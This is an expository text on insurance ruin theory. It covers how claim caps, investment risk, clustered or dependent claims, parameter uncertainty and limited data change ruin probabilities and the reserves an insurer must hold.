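Most insurance policies cap the payout, and excess of loss reinsurance has a similar effect. If no claim can cost the insurer more than K, the adjustment coefficient R exists, so the insurer belongs to the light-tailed regime when judged by the tail of its claim distribution at infinity.

One claim can still ruin an insurer whose surplus is below K. In the heavy standard example, suppose a reinsurer pays the part of each claim above 1,000, at a cost very small enough to ignore. With a starting surplus of 500, this cap prevents only about a quarter of ruins. The others still happen, through claims between 500 and 1,000 or slightly larger ones that still cost the insurer 1,000.

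Asmussen and Pihlsgård (2004), in *Performance analysis with truncated heavy-tailed distributions*, tested which formula suits such an insurer. Actuaries often defend heavy-tailed models of capped claims by saying that they fit better over the relevant range of surplus. Asmussen and Pihlsgård capped Pareto claims at 10, 100 and 1,000 and simulated the ruin probability at two loadings. The light-tailed formula Ce^(−Ru) was "virtually always better" than the single-claim formula, even for surpluses below the cap, where they had expected the single-claim formula to be better.

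Asmussen and Pihlsgård's conclusion seems too strong for high caps. With a cap of 1,000 in the heavy standard example, R is about 0.0121 and C is about 0.106. At u = 100 the light-tailed formula gives 0.032, about nine times the true value of 0.0036, while the single-claim formula gives 0.0019. At u = 0 the light-tailed formula gives 0.106 instead of 0.833. Some of their graphs span sixty powers of ten, so an error of this size would hardly show. Asmussen and Pihlsgård also prove that C is close to 1/((α − 1) ln K) for large K, so C tends to zero as the cap rises, although the ruin probability at u = 0 stays near ρ. The light-tailed formula does better for low caps. With a cap of 50, C is 0.60.

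For surpluses well above the cap the light-tailed formula is right, but the losses behind it are still large single claims. Asmussen and Pihlsgård show that for Pareto claims

RK ≈ (α − 1) ln K + ln ln K + a constant.

Each additional K of surplus multiplies the ruin probability by e^(−RK), which is K^(−(α−1)) up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The probability that a given record low comes from a claim near the cap has about the same order. Each additional K of surplus therefore requires roughly one more claim near the cap for ruin to occur.

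Exponential tilting gives the typical path to ruin. From a surplus of 10,000 with a cap of 1,000, ruin takes about 5,300 units of time. In that period about eight claims reach the cap and a few more come close to it. Normally, a claim reaches the cap once in 126 million units of time. Between these large claims the surplus grows at almost its usual rate. On a graph covering the whole period, the path resembles the steady decline of light-tailed ruin, but nearly all of the decline happens in about a dozen drops.

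### Counting the large claims

Rhee, Blanchet and Zwart (2016), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Lévy Processes and Random Walks*, turn this kind of counting into a general theorem for power-law claims. The theorem covers events that require a process to depart from its average path by an amount proportional to n over a period of length n. Let p be the expected number of claims larger than n in that period, which is about 8/n² in the heavy standard example. If the event requires at least J large claims, its probability is of order p^J. When the event happens, the path usually contains exactly J large claims and behaves as usual between them, which is the single-claim principle when J = 1.

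*Sample Path Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Lévy Processes and Random Walks* applies the theorem to reinsurance. Suppose losses must reach a level a, measured in units of n, and no claim can exceed b. Then J is a/b rounded up to a whole number. The theorem does not apply if a/b is a whole number, because that many claims of the maximum size would only just reach the level, and ordinary fluctuations would determine whether losses reached it.

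*Understanding Rare but Catastrophic Events via Heavy-tailed Large Deviations* (Rhee, 2019) illustrates the case J = 3. In the heavy standard example, the ruin probability from a surplus of 2,500 is about 3 in a million without a cap. With a cap of 1,000, ruin takes three large claims instead of one. The formula Ce^(−Ru) then gives a probability of 7 in 10¹⁵, and a three-claim approximation that Asmussen and Pihlsgård adapt from Jelenković gives 5 in 10¹⁵. The cap therefore prevents practically all ruins from this surplus, compared with a quarter of ruins from a surplus of 500.

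Rhee adds that this kind of reinsurance makes no difference when claims are light-tailed. In the standard light-tailed example, a cap of 10 raises R only from 0.1667 to 0.1669 and lowers the ruin probability for u = 50 by about 1%.

Later papers extend the theory to Weibull claims (2017) and lognormal claims (2024). With Weibull claims, both the number and the sizes of the large claims matter. Claims of sizes x₁, x₂, … have a joint probability of about e^(−(x₁^β + x₂^β + …)). Since β is below 1, a given total is most likely when the sizes are as unequal as the cap allows. If the insurer's surplus is 2.5 times the cap, ruin is most likely to come from two claims at the cap and one of about half the cap. With power-law claims, the sizes can vary widely as long as three of them together exceed the surplus.

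### Tails that are only just light

A cap cuts the tail off at one point. Suppose instead that very large claims become gradually rarer, so that a claim exceeds x with probability

e^(−x/100)(1 + x/2)^(−3).

This is the heavy standard tail multiplied by a slow exponential. The mean claim is now 0.98. The tail is light, but at a premium of 1.2 there is no R, because m(r) is finite only up to r = 0.01, where the curve is still below the line (0.010 against 0.012).

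Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller (2004), in *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes*, study claims of this type, which mathematicians call convolution equivalent. For some positive rate r₀, here 0.01, they satisfy two conditions as x grows:

F̄(x + y)/F̄(x) → e^(−r₀y) for every fixed y, and P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) → 2m(r₀), which is finite.

If r₀ were zero, these would be the properties of a subexponential distribution. Exponential claims meet the first condition but not the second.

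When claims are convolution-equivalent, a large sum still comes mainly from one large claim. Splitting a loss of x into two claims leaves the factor e^(−x/100) unchanged because the exponents add. But each large claim adds a power-law factor, so two large claims are much less likely than one. Beck, Blath and Scheutzow (2015), in *A new class of large claim size distributions*, give another light-tailed example, with a density proportional to e^(−x)/(1 + x²). When the sum of two such claims is very large, the smaller claim stays within a bounded range. The ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) tends to about 5.05 instead of 2 because even a modest second claim makes it appreciably more likely that the first is large enough for the sum to exceed x.

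The same effect changes the ruin formula. Let δ be the average of e^(r₀L), where L is the drop to a record low. If one of n drops is very large, each of the others reduces the size it needs to have, and so multiplies its probability by δ on average. Therefore P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > u)/F̄_I(u) tends to nδⁿ⁻¹ instead of n. Putting this into the Pollaczek–Khinchine series gives

ψ(u) ~ [ρ(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρδ)²] F̄_I(u), provided that ρδ < 1.

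When r₀ = 0 and δ = 1, this is the Embrechts–Veraverbeke theorem. The factor F̄_I(u) accounts for the single large claim, as in heavy-tailed ruin, while δ comes from exponentially reweighted ordinary claims, as in light-tailed ruin. In the example, ρδ is 5/6 and the multiplier in square brackets is about 5.4.

Griffin and Maller describe the path to ruin from a large surplus. At first the claims follow a tilted distribution, with rate r₀ in place of R. After an exponentially distributed time whose mean does not depend on u, a single claim takes the surplus from near its starting value to near zero. If this claim does not cause ruin, ruin follows soon afterwards.

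In the example, the mean wait is 500 units of time, whether the insurer starts with 5,000 or 50,000. During the wait, the surplus grows by 0.18 per unit of time instead of the normal 0.22, a difference an observer could easily miss. Klüppelberg and colleagues' formula gives a mean deficit of about 92, also regardless of the starting surplus. With the original heavy tail, both the time to ruin and the deficit grow in proportion to the starting surplus u.

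Griffin and Maller regard this model as a realistic compromise because it allows disasters but not disproportionate deficits. Whether an insurer falls into this class depends on its premium as well as its claims. In the example, R is missing only if the loading exceeds 1.9%. Below that, if a large surplus is lost, the most likely cause is a steady decline. A higher premium makes ruin less likely, but it can also change the typical cause of ruin from an accumulation of claims to a single claim.

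For some distributions, R fails to exist only at unrealistic loadings. Inverse Gaussian claims, a standard example of the class, have a tail close to x^(−3/2)e^(−r₀x). Substituting their moment generating function into the equation for R shows that R can fail to exist only if the loading is above 100%, however variable the claims are. The intermediate regime therefore matters more in practice for power-law claims with a slow exponential cutoff than for inverse Gaussian claims.

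### The part of the tail that matters

Glynn and Olvera-Cravioto proved a theorem about two claim distributions that have the same mean and the same tail up to some level y, when claims are regularly varying. If y is large enough compared with the starting surplus, the two ruin probabilities are almost equal, whatever happens to the tail beyond y. Glynn uses this result to answer the complaint that heavy-tailed models assume a particular shape for the entire tail, which an insurer can never fully observe.

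In the heavy standard example with a surplus of 1,000, capping claims at 2,000 prevents about 25% of ruins, but capping them at 10,000 prevents only 1%. The cap of 10,000 gives the claims an adjustment coefficient, which puts the insurer in the light-tailed regime in the limit of large u, but its ruin probability at a surplus of 1,000 barely changes. With this cap, an insurer with a surplus of 100,000 would need about ten huge claims to be ruined, while one with a surplus of 20 would mostly be at risk from ordinary claims. How ruin happens therefore depends on the surplus relative to claim size and on the loading, as well as on whether the tail is formally light or heavy.

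## How small losses can produce heavy-tailed ruin

In the models so far, the ruin probability ψ(u) falls slowly only if single claims can be very large. This depends on assuming that the surplus earns no return, claims arrive independently, and the claim distribution is known. If any of these assumptions fails, ψ(u) can fall as a power of u, or level off above zero, even if every claim is exponentially distributed.

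### Investing the surplus

Suppose the insurer keeps its whole surplus in a risky asset, such as a share index, with mean return a and volatility σ per year. The standard model for the asset's price is geometric Brownian motion, in which the logarithm of the price changes over a year by a normally distributed amount with mean a − σ²/2 and variance σ². The mean price grows at rate a, but the median price grows only at rate a − σ²/2, because a few very good outcomes pull up the mean.

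*In the insurance business risky investments are dangerous* (Frolova, Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov, 2002) shows that with exponential claims

ψ(u) ~ Ku^(−p), where p = 2a/σ² − 1,

for some positive constant K, provided that p is positive. If p is negative, ruin is certain for every u.

The exponent p is an adjustment coefficient on a logarithmic scale. When the surplus is large, a year's premiums and claims are small compared with it, so the logarithm of the surplus behaves like a Brownian motion with drift a − σ²/2 and variance σ². The adjustment coefficient of a Brownian motion is twice the drift divided by the variance, which here is p. Since the logarithm starts at ln u, the probability of ruin decays like e^(−p ln u), which equals u^(−p).

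Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny (2010) make this argument rigorous for general claims in *Ruin probability in the presence of risky investments*. They divide each future claim by the asset's growth up to that time, which gives the amount the insurer would need today to pay it. Ruin occurs only if the sum of these amounts exceeds u. A long market slump increases the amount needed today for every later claim, and the sum has a power-law tail with exponent p.

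For a = 0.08 and σ = 0.2, the exponent is 3, so doubling a large surplus divides the ruin probability by about 8. Raising σ to 0.4 reduces the exponent to zero. Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny show that ruin is certain in this borderline case too, as long as claims have no upper limit. The mean price still grows by 8% a year, but the logarithm of the price has no drift, so it eventually falls below any given level. An insurer that charges exactly the fair premium is ruined for much the same reason.

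The premium affects K but not p. The power law holds even if premiums fall short of expected claims, because investment income can cover the gap. The condition σ² < 2a replaces the net profit condition as the requirement for avoiding certain ruin.

The table applies this to the light-tailed standard example, with one unit of time equal to a year. The last column comes from numerically solving an equation that Promyslov, Romanov and Yurieva (2026) derive in *Exact solution of the ruin problem with proportional investments*.

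| Starting surplus u | ψ(u), no investment | ψ(u), all invested, a = 0.08, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.0066 |
| 50 | 0.00020 | 0.00039 |
| 100 | 0.000000048 | 0.000046 |

Investing lowers the insurer's probability of ruin when its surplus is below about 43 and raises it when the surplus is higher. At a low surplus, the main threat is a run of bad claims, which the 8% return helps the insurer escape. That threat becomes negligible as the surplus grows, leaving investment losses as the main danger. With investment, the ruin probability is about 43u^(−3) for large u.

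If an insurer that starts with 1,000 is ruined, the main cause is almost always poor investment returns. Conditional on ruin, exponential tilting changes the drift of the asset's logarithm from 0.06 to −0.06 a year, so the surplus typically takes about 77 years to shrink from 1,000 to 10. Ordinary claims then exhaust what is left. Claims during the decline are no larger or more frequent than usual, and the largest in 77 years is typically about 5.

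Claims look normal before both kinds of ruin, but when small losses cause it, the surplus declines visibly first. An insurer that closes when its surplus falls from 1,000 to 200 avoids almost every ruin of this kind, whereas the same rule prevented only one in 50 with Pareto claims. However, almost all of these closures are unnecessary, because about 0.8% of insurers ever fall that far and only about one in 180,000 of those would have been ruined.

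#### How much to invest

If the insurer keeps a fixed fraction κ of its surplus in the asset and the rest in cash without interest, the mean return and the volatility are both multiplied by κ, and the exponent becomes 2a/(κσ²) − 1. With σ = 0.4, the exponent is 1 when the insurer invests half its surplus and 3 when it invests a quarter. Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov (2015, *In the Life Insurance Business Risky Investments are Dangerous*) point out that such a formula shows how much a company can invest without making ruin certain.

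However small the fraction is, ψ(u) still falls only as a power of u, because the amount at risk grows with the surplus. According to earlier work that Promyslov and colleagues cite, if an insurer with light-tailed claims invests a constant sum instead, its ruin probability falls exponentially.

Antipov and Kabanov (2026), in *On Integral Equations in the Ruin Theory with Risky Investments*, write that risky investment makes the classical theory "obsolete". This seems too strong for insurers with realistic reserves. Promyslov and colleagues show that the power law becomes accurate only when u is well above

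2(c − λμ)/σ²,

where σ is the volatility of the whole portfolio. In the table's example this threshold is only 10. In one of theirs, the insurer receives ten claims a year, has a loading of 10%, and invests 30% of its surplus in an asset with a volatility of 25%. The threshold is then about 356 average claims, while a well-capitalised insurer of this kind holds at most about 40. At a surplus of 20, the ruin probability falls locally like u^(−3), although the exponent in the limit is 13.6.

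The limiting formula can also lead to poor investment decisions. For the same insurer with a surplus of 35, the optimal share of the surplus to invest is 24% under the exact solution but 54% under the limiting formula. Following the formula raises the ruin probability from 0.0054 to 0.0087.

#### Extensions and annuities

Claims need not be exponential for the ruin probability to decay with exponent p. Pergamenshchikov and Zeitouny assume only that claims have a finite moment of an order slightly above p. If σ = 0.25, then p is 1.56, and even the Pareto claims of the heavy standard example meet this condition. For those claims, investing slows the decay of the ruin probability from u^(−2) to u^(−1.56), and market losses replace a single large claim as the usual cause of ruin.

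Two recent papers extend the result further. *Exact asymptotics of the ruin probability in the Sparre Andersen model* (2026) covers waiting times that need not be exponential and asset prices that can jump. Antipov and Kabanov allow infinitely many very small claims in any period, to approximate a business with a large number of them.

Papers by Antipov and Kabanov and by Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov also cover companies that sell annuities. Such a company pays out steadily and gains a lump sum when a policyholder's death releases the money set aside for future payments. All its jumps are upwards, so it can't suffer a sudden loss. Its ruin probability still falls as a power of u with the same exponent p.

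### Claims that arrive together

A hailstorm can damage thousands of cars at once. Klinge and Schmeck, in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, represent such events by letting claims follow a random business clock. The clock runs at the same average speed as the calendar but sometimes jumps forward, and all the claims due during the skipped period then arrive together. The expected claims per unit of time and the distribution of each claim stay the same.

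If the jumps are light-tailed, ψ(u) still falls exponentially, but the adjustment coefficient R is smaller. In one of their examples, the clock moves steadily at half speed and also jumps forward by half a unit about once per unit of time. Applying this clock to the light standard example lowers R from 0.167 to 0.148.

If the jumps have a power-law tail, so does the ruin probability. Klinge and Schmeck consider a clock that moves steadily at speed 0.9 and has one Pareto-distributed jump per unit of time, of mean length 0.1. Only a tenth of all claims therefore fall due during jumps. If the chance of a jump longer than x falls as x^(−2), their formula for the light standard example gives

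ψ(u) ~ 1/(80u).

At u = 1,000 this probability is 1 in 80,000, compared with less than 1 in 10⁷² when the same claims arrive separately. With a heavier tail for the jumps, the exponent of u can be as close to zero as we like.

An insurer with a surplus of 1,000 is typically ruined by a single jump, in which more than a thousand claims arrive at once. The largest of a thousand claims is usually only 7 or 8, so the enormous loss comes from the number of claims.

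Klinge and Schmeck prove that the total cost of claims is still a compound Poisson process if we count each group of simultaneous claims as one claim, as Rolski does. The model then belongs to the heavy-tailed regime, and the usual single-claim theorem applies. Individual claims follow an exponential distribution but event totals follow a power law, so an analyst who studies individual claims would recommend very different reserves from one who studies event totals.

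In a real business, the power law holds only up to a limit, because a storm cannot produce more claims than there are insured houses. As with capped claims, this limit makes little difference if the surplus is well below the total cost of one claim on every policy.

### Long bad spells

Claims can also depend on one another without arriving together. Road conditions, the weather or the economy might raise the claim rate for a long period. In *Ruin Problem and How Fast Stochastic Processes Mix*, Embrechts and Samorodnitsky (2003) ask when such changes affect the ruin probability. They also use a random clock whose long-run average speed is 1. They measure how quickly the average speed settles by the probability that, at some time after u, the average so far still differs from 1 by more than a small fixed amount.

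The first case is an insurer whose ruin probability, ψ(u), is already a power law. If the clock's probability falls faster than ψ(u), then under mild conditions the clock does not change ψ(u) in the limit. If the clock settles slowly enough, ψ(u) instead approaches the ruin probability of an insurer whose claims cost exactly their average amount per unit of business time, so the sizes of individual claims no longer matter.

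This result is stated for heavy-tailed claims, but the main steps of the proof also work for exponential claims if the clock is independent of them. Ruin can happen in two ways. The clock can run so fast that even average claims exhaust the surplus, or total claims can be unusually large for the amount of business time that has passed. With exponential claims, the probability of the second is exponentially small, and so negligible compared with any power law.

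Suppose, for instance, that the insurer in the light standard example alternates between quiet and bad spells. During a bad spell, two claims arrive per unit of time instead of the long-run average of one, so the surplus falls by 0.8 per unit of time. The chance of a bad spell lasting longer than x falls as x^(−3), while the lengths of quiet spells have a light tail. Ruin from a large surplus then requires one very long bad spell, and ψ(u) falls as u^(−2), as it does with the heavy standard claims. Losing 1,000 in a bad spell takes about 1,250 units of time and 2,500 claims, of which the largest is typically about 8.

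A long spell can ruin an insurer as a large claim can, but an insurer that notices the higher claim rate has plenty of time to raise its premium or stop selling policies. A long spell also would not cause ruin by itself if claims arrived at a rate of only 1.1 during bad spells, because a premium of 1.2 would still cover them on average.

Bad spells are much less dangerous when their lengths are exponentially distributed. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (Palmowski, 2021) surveys models in which a finite-state Markov chain sets the claim rate, so the time spent in each state is exponentially distributed. With light-tailed claims, these models still have a counterpart to the Cramér asymptotic, in which the ruin probability decays exponentially as initial capital grows. Changing conditions therefore produce a power law only if bad conditions can last for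 a very long time.

Dependence can slow the decay of ψ(u) even without distinct spells. Glynn considers losses that follow fractional Brownian motion, a variant of Brownian motion with correlated changes. This model arises when claims are paid as long streams instead of lump sums. Its parameter H, here between 1/2 and 1, sets how slowly the correlation between distant changes fades. For large u, the logarithm of ψ(u) is proportional to −u^(2−2H). With H = 3/4, ψ(u) falls roughly like e^(−k√u) for some constant k, as it would with Weibull claims of shape 1/2, even though the surplus never jumps.

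Embrechts and Samorodnitsky use the same process to disturb their clock, and find that it has no effect in the limit when an insurer's ruin probability follows a power law. For an insurer with exponential claims and H above 1/2, it would be the main danger. Dependence therefore matters only when the ruin probability would be small enough without it.

### An unknown parameter that never changes

Suppose that claims are independent and exponential given their rate parameter Θ, which is one divided by the mean claim. Θ is drawn at random once, at the start, and the insurer does not know its value. Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel studied models of this kind in 2011.

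Let Θ have a gamma distribution with density 4θ²e^(−2θ). Given Θ, a claim exceeds x with probability e^(−Θx). Averaging over Θ gives

P(X > x) = ∫_0^∞ e^(−θx) · 4θ²e^(−2θ) dθ = (1 + x/2)^(−3).

This is the claim distribution of the heavy standard example, but all of an insurer's claims now share the same Θ. A sample of one claim from each of many such insurers would look Pareto, while the claims of any one insurer would look exponential.

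The ruin probability is very different from that of the heavy standard example. With one claim per unit of time and a premium of 1.2, the net profit condition holds only if the mean claim 1/Θ is below 1.2, so Θ must exceed θ₀ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If Θ is at or below θ₀, ruin is certain. If Θ = θ is above it, the exact formula for exponential claims gives a ruin probability of (θ₀/θ)e^(−(θ−θ₀)u). Averaging over all values gives

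ψ(u) = P(Θ ≤ θ₀) + ∫_θ₀^∞ (θ₀/θ)e^(−(θ−θ₀)u) · 4θ²e^(−2θ) dθ.

The first term is 0.234 and does not depend on u. The integral is approximately 0.52/u for large u. So ψ(u) is 0.282 at u = 10, 0.239 at u = 100 and 0.2345 at u = 1,000. If the claims were independent draws from the same Pareto distribution, ψ(u) would be 0.0036 at u = 100 and would tend to zero as u grows.

No reserve can lower the ruin probability below 23.4%, because nearly a quarter of these insurers charge too little. Their surplus falls steadily on average because of claims that are normal for their value of Θ, so a larger reserve only delays their ruin. Raising the premium to 1.4 lowers the minimum ruin probability to 17%, but lowering it to 1% takes a premium of about 4.6, even though the expected claim is only 1.

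The floor disappears if the insurer can rule out every value of Θ that breaks the net profit condition. Suppose it knows only that Θ is above θ₀, and the gamma distribution otherwise still applies. Then ψ(u) is about 0.68/u, or 0.0068 at u = 100. For each possible Θ, the ruin probability falls exponentially as u grows, but values just above θ₀ have an adjustment coefficient R close to zero. At large u, these barely profitable cases account for almost all of the ruin probability. If the insurer could also rule out every value below 1, R would be at least 1/6 and ψ(u) would fall exponentially.

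An insurer would eventually adjust its premium, since it gradually learns Θ from its own claims. Choosing its reserve size while it has only a limited sample of claims is a separate problem.

### Testing whether single claims are to blame

In all these models, ψ(u) looks like the ruin probability of an insurer with very large claims. To test whether such claims cause this, suppose the insurer pays almost nothing for excess of loss reinsurance that caps every claim at 10.

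In the standard heavy-tailed example, this makes ruin from a surplus of 1,000 practically impossible. It has almost no effect when the clock jumps or a bad spell lasts a long time, because only about one exponential claim in 22,000 is larger than 10. With risky investments, the power-law exponent remains 2a/σ² − 1. With the unknown Θ, the floor on the ruin probability falls by only about 0.01 percentage points.

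The most useful precaution depends on the cause of ruin. Reinsurance that caps the total cost of an event protects against a storm, and a limit on the sum invested protects against a market slump. If the cause is a long bad spell or an unlucky value of Θ, the insurer needs to raise the premium as soon as it can tell from the claims that the current one is too low. A slowly falling ψ(u) is not enough to show that one large claim is to blame, and an insurer that assumes so may buy protection that barely reduces its risk of ruin.

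## Setting a reserve when the loss distribution must be learnt

The reserve calculations so far assume that the insurer knows its claim distribution, or at least which family it belongs to. In practice, the insurer has only a record of past claims. It can almost always compute an adjustment coefficient from that record, even when the true distribution is heavy-tailed and has no adjustment coefficient.

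### An estimate that nearly always exists

Suppose the insurer has recorded n net losses Y₁, …, Yₙ, each a claim minus the premiums collected while waiting for it. The natural estimate R̂ of the adjustment coefficient is the positive solution of

(e^(rY₁) + … + e^(rYₙ))/n = 1.

This equation has exactly one positive solution whenever the record has an overall profit and at least one net loss, by the same convexity argument as for R. This holds even if the true claims are heavy-tailed, because any finite set of recorded claims is bounded.

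In the heavy standard example, one claim in 1,000 exceeds 18, so the largest of 1,000 claims is typically near that level. Capping the claims at 18 is a rough stand-in for such a record. With the cap, the adjustment coefficient is 0.097, and Lundberg's bound gives a reserve of 142 for a ruin probability of at most one in a million. The true ruin probability at that reserve, with uncapped claims, is more than 1 in 1,000.

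More data improve the reserve estimate only slowly. The largest of a million claims is typically near 198, and a cap there gives a coefficient of 0.039 and a reserve of about 350, while the insurer needs about 4,470. The coefficient falls roughly like (ln K)/K by Asmussen and Pihlsgård's formula, and the cap K here grows only as the cube root of the number of claims. If R̂ keeps drifting down as the record lengthens, probably no true R exists.

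With exponential claims, not having seen the far tail makes very little difference to the insurer. The largest of 1,000 claims is typically near 6.9, and capping claims at that size changes the adjustment coefficient R from 0.167 to 0.169.

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, prove a similar contrast for the probability that a sum of n independent losses exceeds its mean by an amount proportional to n. They truncate the loss distribution and study how high the cutoff must be for the estimate to stay accurate. A cutoff proportional to ln n is enough for light tails. For power-law tails, a cutoff much below n removes the single large losses that cause the event, so the estimate misses almost all of the probability. They prove that the estimate is reliable if the cutoff grows faster than some power of n with exponent above 1.

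The amount of data needed therefore differs greatly between heavy and light tails. The largest of N power-law losses grows like N^(1/α), so N must grow at least about as fast as n^α. The probability being estimated is of order n^(1−α), so the insurer needs more observations than one divided by that probability. For light tails, the cutoff is high enough if N grows like some power of n, while the probability falls exponentially.

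The usual error bars are also an unreliable guide to the uncertainty. The bootstrap recomputes an estimate on many samples drawn from the observed data, none of which can contain a loss larger than the largest observed. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with heavy tails, the bootstrap vastly understated the uncertainty, even when the sample size approached one divided by the target probability. Fitting a power law to the largest observations helped somewhat but introduced bias. The fitted exponent was still useful for identifying cases where the bootstrap was likely to fail.

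An insurer with 1,000 heavy-tailed claims could easily tell that they are not exponential, since the largest would be near 18, compared with about 7 for exponential claims. But it could not tell how the tail continues. Among 1,000 claims, the expected number above 18 is 1 for the heavy-tailed distribution and 0.84 for the earlier version whose tail carries an extra factor of e^(−x/100). No statistical test could reliably separate the two with so few data, yet at a surplus of 1,000 their ruin probabilities differ by a factor of about 100,000.

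### How far beyond the surplus

An earlier theorem by Olvera-Cravioto and Glynn shows that an insurer with regularly varying claims needs to know only the mean claim and the tail up to a level y far above its starting surplus. Glynn's precise condition is that y divided by that surplus tends to infinity.

With Poisson arrivals, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the stronger result that an insurer that knows the mean claim and the tail up to u exactly also knows ψ(u) exactly, whatever the tail beyond u. The drops to successive record lows can total at most u only if each drop is at most u, and the density of a drop at such a size depends only on the mean claim and the tail up to u.

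The difficulty then lies in estimating the mean. In the heavy example, the portions of claims in excess of 1,000 contribute four millionths to a mean claim of 1. Dividing this by the safety loading of 0.2 gives 0.00002, the large-u approximation to ψ(1,000). To learn this ruin probability from the mean, the insurer would need to know the mean to within about a millionth, but the average of 1,000 claims has a standard error of 0.055.

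Only about one claim in 126 million exceeds 1,000, so an insurer with a realistic record cannot observe the tail directly and has to extrapolate. Suppose it assumes a power law and estimates α from the largest 50 of its 1,000 claims. The standard error is then about α/√50, or 0.42 when α is 3. With the mean claim fixed at 1, the reserve for a one-in-a-million ruin probability is about 28,000 if α is one standard error below 3, and 1,400 if it is one standard error above. This range does not account for the possibility that the tail is not a power law.

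### Why the plug-in reserve misses its target

Even when claims are known to be light-tailed, estimating R and substituting it into the reserve rule gives too high a ruin probability. Henkes, van Parys and Zwart prove this in *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models*. Their insurer has n independent past net losses and wants a ruin probability of at most

δ = e^(−hn)

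for some fixed h > 0. The tolerance shrinks as the record grows. If δ stayed fixed, R̂ would converge to R and the error would eventually become harmless. When ln(1/δ) is proportional to n, an unrepresentative sample can be about as likely as the ruin the insurer is trying to prevent.

The insurer counts as safe if the probability of eventual ruin, taken over both the past sample and the independent future, falls at least as fast as e^(−hn). For δ = e^(−hn), the plug-in reserve ln(1/δ)/R̂ equals hn/R̂.

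Let P be the true distribution of net losses and suppose the sample happens to look as if it came from another distribution, Q. A theorem of Sanov's puts the probability of this at about e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, a measure of how far apart the two are. The insurer then holds hn/R(Q), and ruin from that reserve has a probability of about e^(−nhR(P)/R(Q)). Multiplying the two gives a total exponent, per observation, of

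D + hR(P)/R(Q).

At Q = P this equals h, as intended. Moving a small amount of probability, of order ε, from positive net losses to negative ones raises R(Q) and lowers the second term, both in proportion to ε. The relative entropy D rises only in proportion to ε². For small enough ε the total is therefore below h, and the ruin probability exceeds its target by a factor that grows exponentially with n. The most likely way to miss the target is for a slightly lucky sample to make the reserve too small and for future losses to exhaust it.

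In the light standard example, suppose the insurer knows that claims and waiting times are exponential and estimates only their means, from 1,000 claims. For an ordinary target of 1 in 1,000, Lundberg's bound averaged over the possible samples is about 1 in 500, which is a moderate error. For a very strict target of one in a million, the average is about 1 in 90,000, which is a serious error.

### The smallest safe reserve

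Henkes and colleagues then find how much the insurer should hold instead. For each model P that might be true, let I_P be the exponent that measures how surprising the observed sample would be under P, so that the sample has a probability of about e^(−nI_P). The safe reserve is n·f*, where

f* = the largest value of (h − I_P)/R(P) over all candidate models P,

or zero if every value is negative. If P is true, the rarity of the sample already supplies I_P of the required exponent. The reserve must supply the remaining h − I_P, and each unit of it supplies R(P). The insurer therefore guards most carefully against models that fit the data fairly well and have a small adjustment coefficient.

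Any rule that is at least f* everywhere is safe, provided it meets a mild continuity condition. Conversely, under mild conditions, a continuous rule that falls below f* for some possible sample is unsafe.

One of the worked examples covers net losses that are the difference between two exponential variables, which is exactly the light standard example. If the average claim in the sample is x̄ and the average premium collected per claim is w̄, with w̄ above x̄, then

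f* = ½[w̄ − x̄ − √((w̄ − x̄)² − 4x̄w̄(e^h − 1))].

The table applies this to samples whose averages happen to equal the true values, 1 and 1.2.

| Claims observed | Reserve for a 1 in 1,000 target | Reserve for a one-in-a-million target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59.0 | No finite reserve |
| 2,000 | 47.1 | 118.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.4 | 86.7 |
| 100,000 | 41.5 | 83.2 |
| Plug-in rule | 41.4 | 82.9 |

With 10,000 claims, the safe reserve for a 1 in 1,000 target is 2% above the plug-in reserve. With 1,000 claims, it is 43% above, and the insurer cannot guarantee a ruin probability below about 1 in 4,000. Below that level, the quantity under the square root is negative, and distributions with almost no profit margin, and hence an R close to zero, fit the sample too well to rule out. A one-in-a-million target requires at least 1,665 claims, however much capital the insurer has.

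The definition of safety has an odd consequence. Suppose the averages are reversed, so that 1,000 claims cost an average of 1.2 each and the insurer collected an average premium of only 1 per claim. For a target of 1 in 1,000, f* is zero, because every profitable model gives such a sample a probability below 1 in 1,000, and so the joint probability of seeing it and then being ruined meets the target without any reserve. For a target of 1 in 10,000, f* is infinite. After seeing such a sample, a sensible insurer would raise its premium to reduce its chance of ruin from then on, which the criterion does not control.

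### One exponential constraint is not enough

The formula for f* is easy to use if the insurer knows which family its claims belong to. Otherwise, the insurer has to limit the candidate models in some other way. The simplest is to assume that E[e^(aY)] ≤ 1 for some known positive a, which guarantees that R is at least a. The safe reserve is then ln(1/δ)/a for every sample consistent with the assumption, as if R were exactly a, so even a long record does not allow a smaller reserve.

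In the light standard example, the true adjustment coefficient R is 0.167. Suppose a = 0.1 and we add to the distribution a net loss of 100 with a probability of 1 in 5.5 million. The new distribution still satisfies the constraint, but its R is only 0.107. A record of 1,000 claims would almost never contain the extra loss, so the insurer cannot use it to rule this distribution out. Making the extra loss larger and rarer brings R as close to 0.1 as we like while adding almost nothing to the relative entropy. For a target ruin probability of 1 in 1,000, the insurer must therefore hold 69, compared with 41 if it knew the distribution, and more data do not reduce this reserve.

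Henkes and colleagues solve this problem by adding a second constraint, E[e^(bY)] ≤ B, where b is larger than a and B is a known number above 1. The probability of a net loss above z is then at most Be^(−bz), so losses near z can contribute only about Be^(−(b−a)z) to E[e^(aY)]. This contribution vanishes as z grows, so very rare, very large losses can no longer lower R to a. The safe reserve now depends on the data. To compute it, the insurer considers each value y between a and b and finds the relative entropy between the observed sample and the nearest allowed distribution with an R of at most y. Each y requires an optimisation over four variables. A separate proof shows that the resulting reserve is safe.

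The constants a, b and B must come from outside the sample. For heavy-tailed claims, E[e^(bY)] is infinite for every positive b, yet the sample average of e^(bY) is always finite. The second constraint therefore holds only if claims are light-tailed, which a finite record cannot establish.

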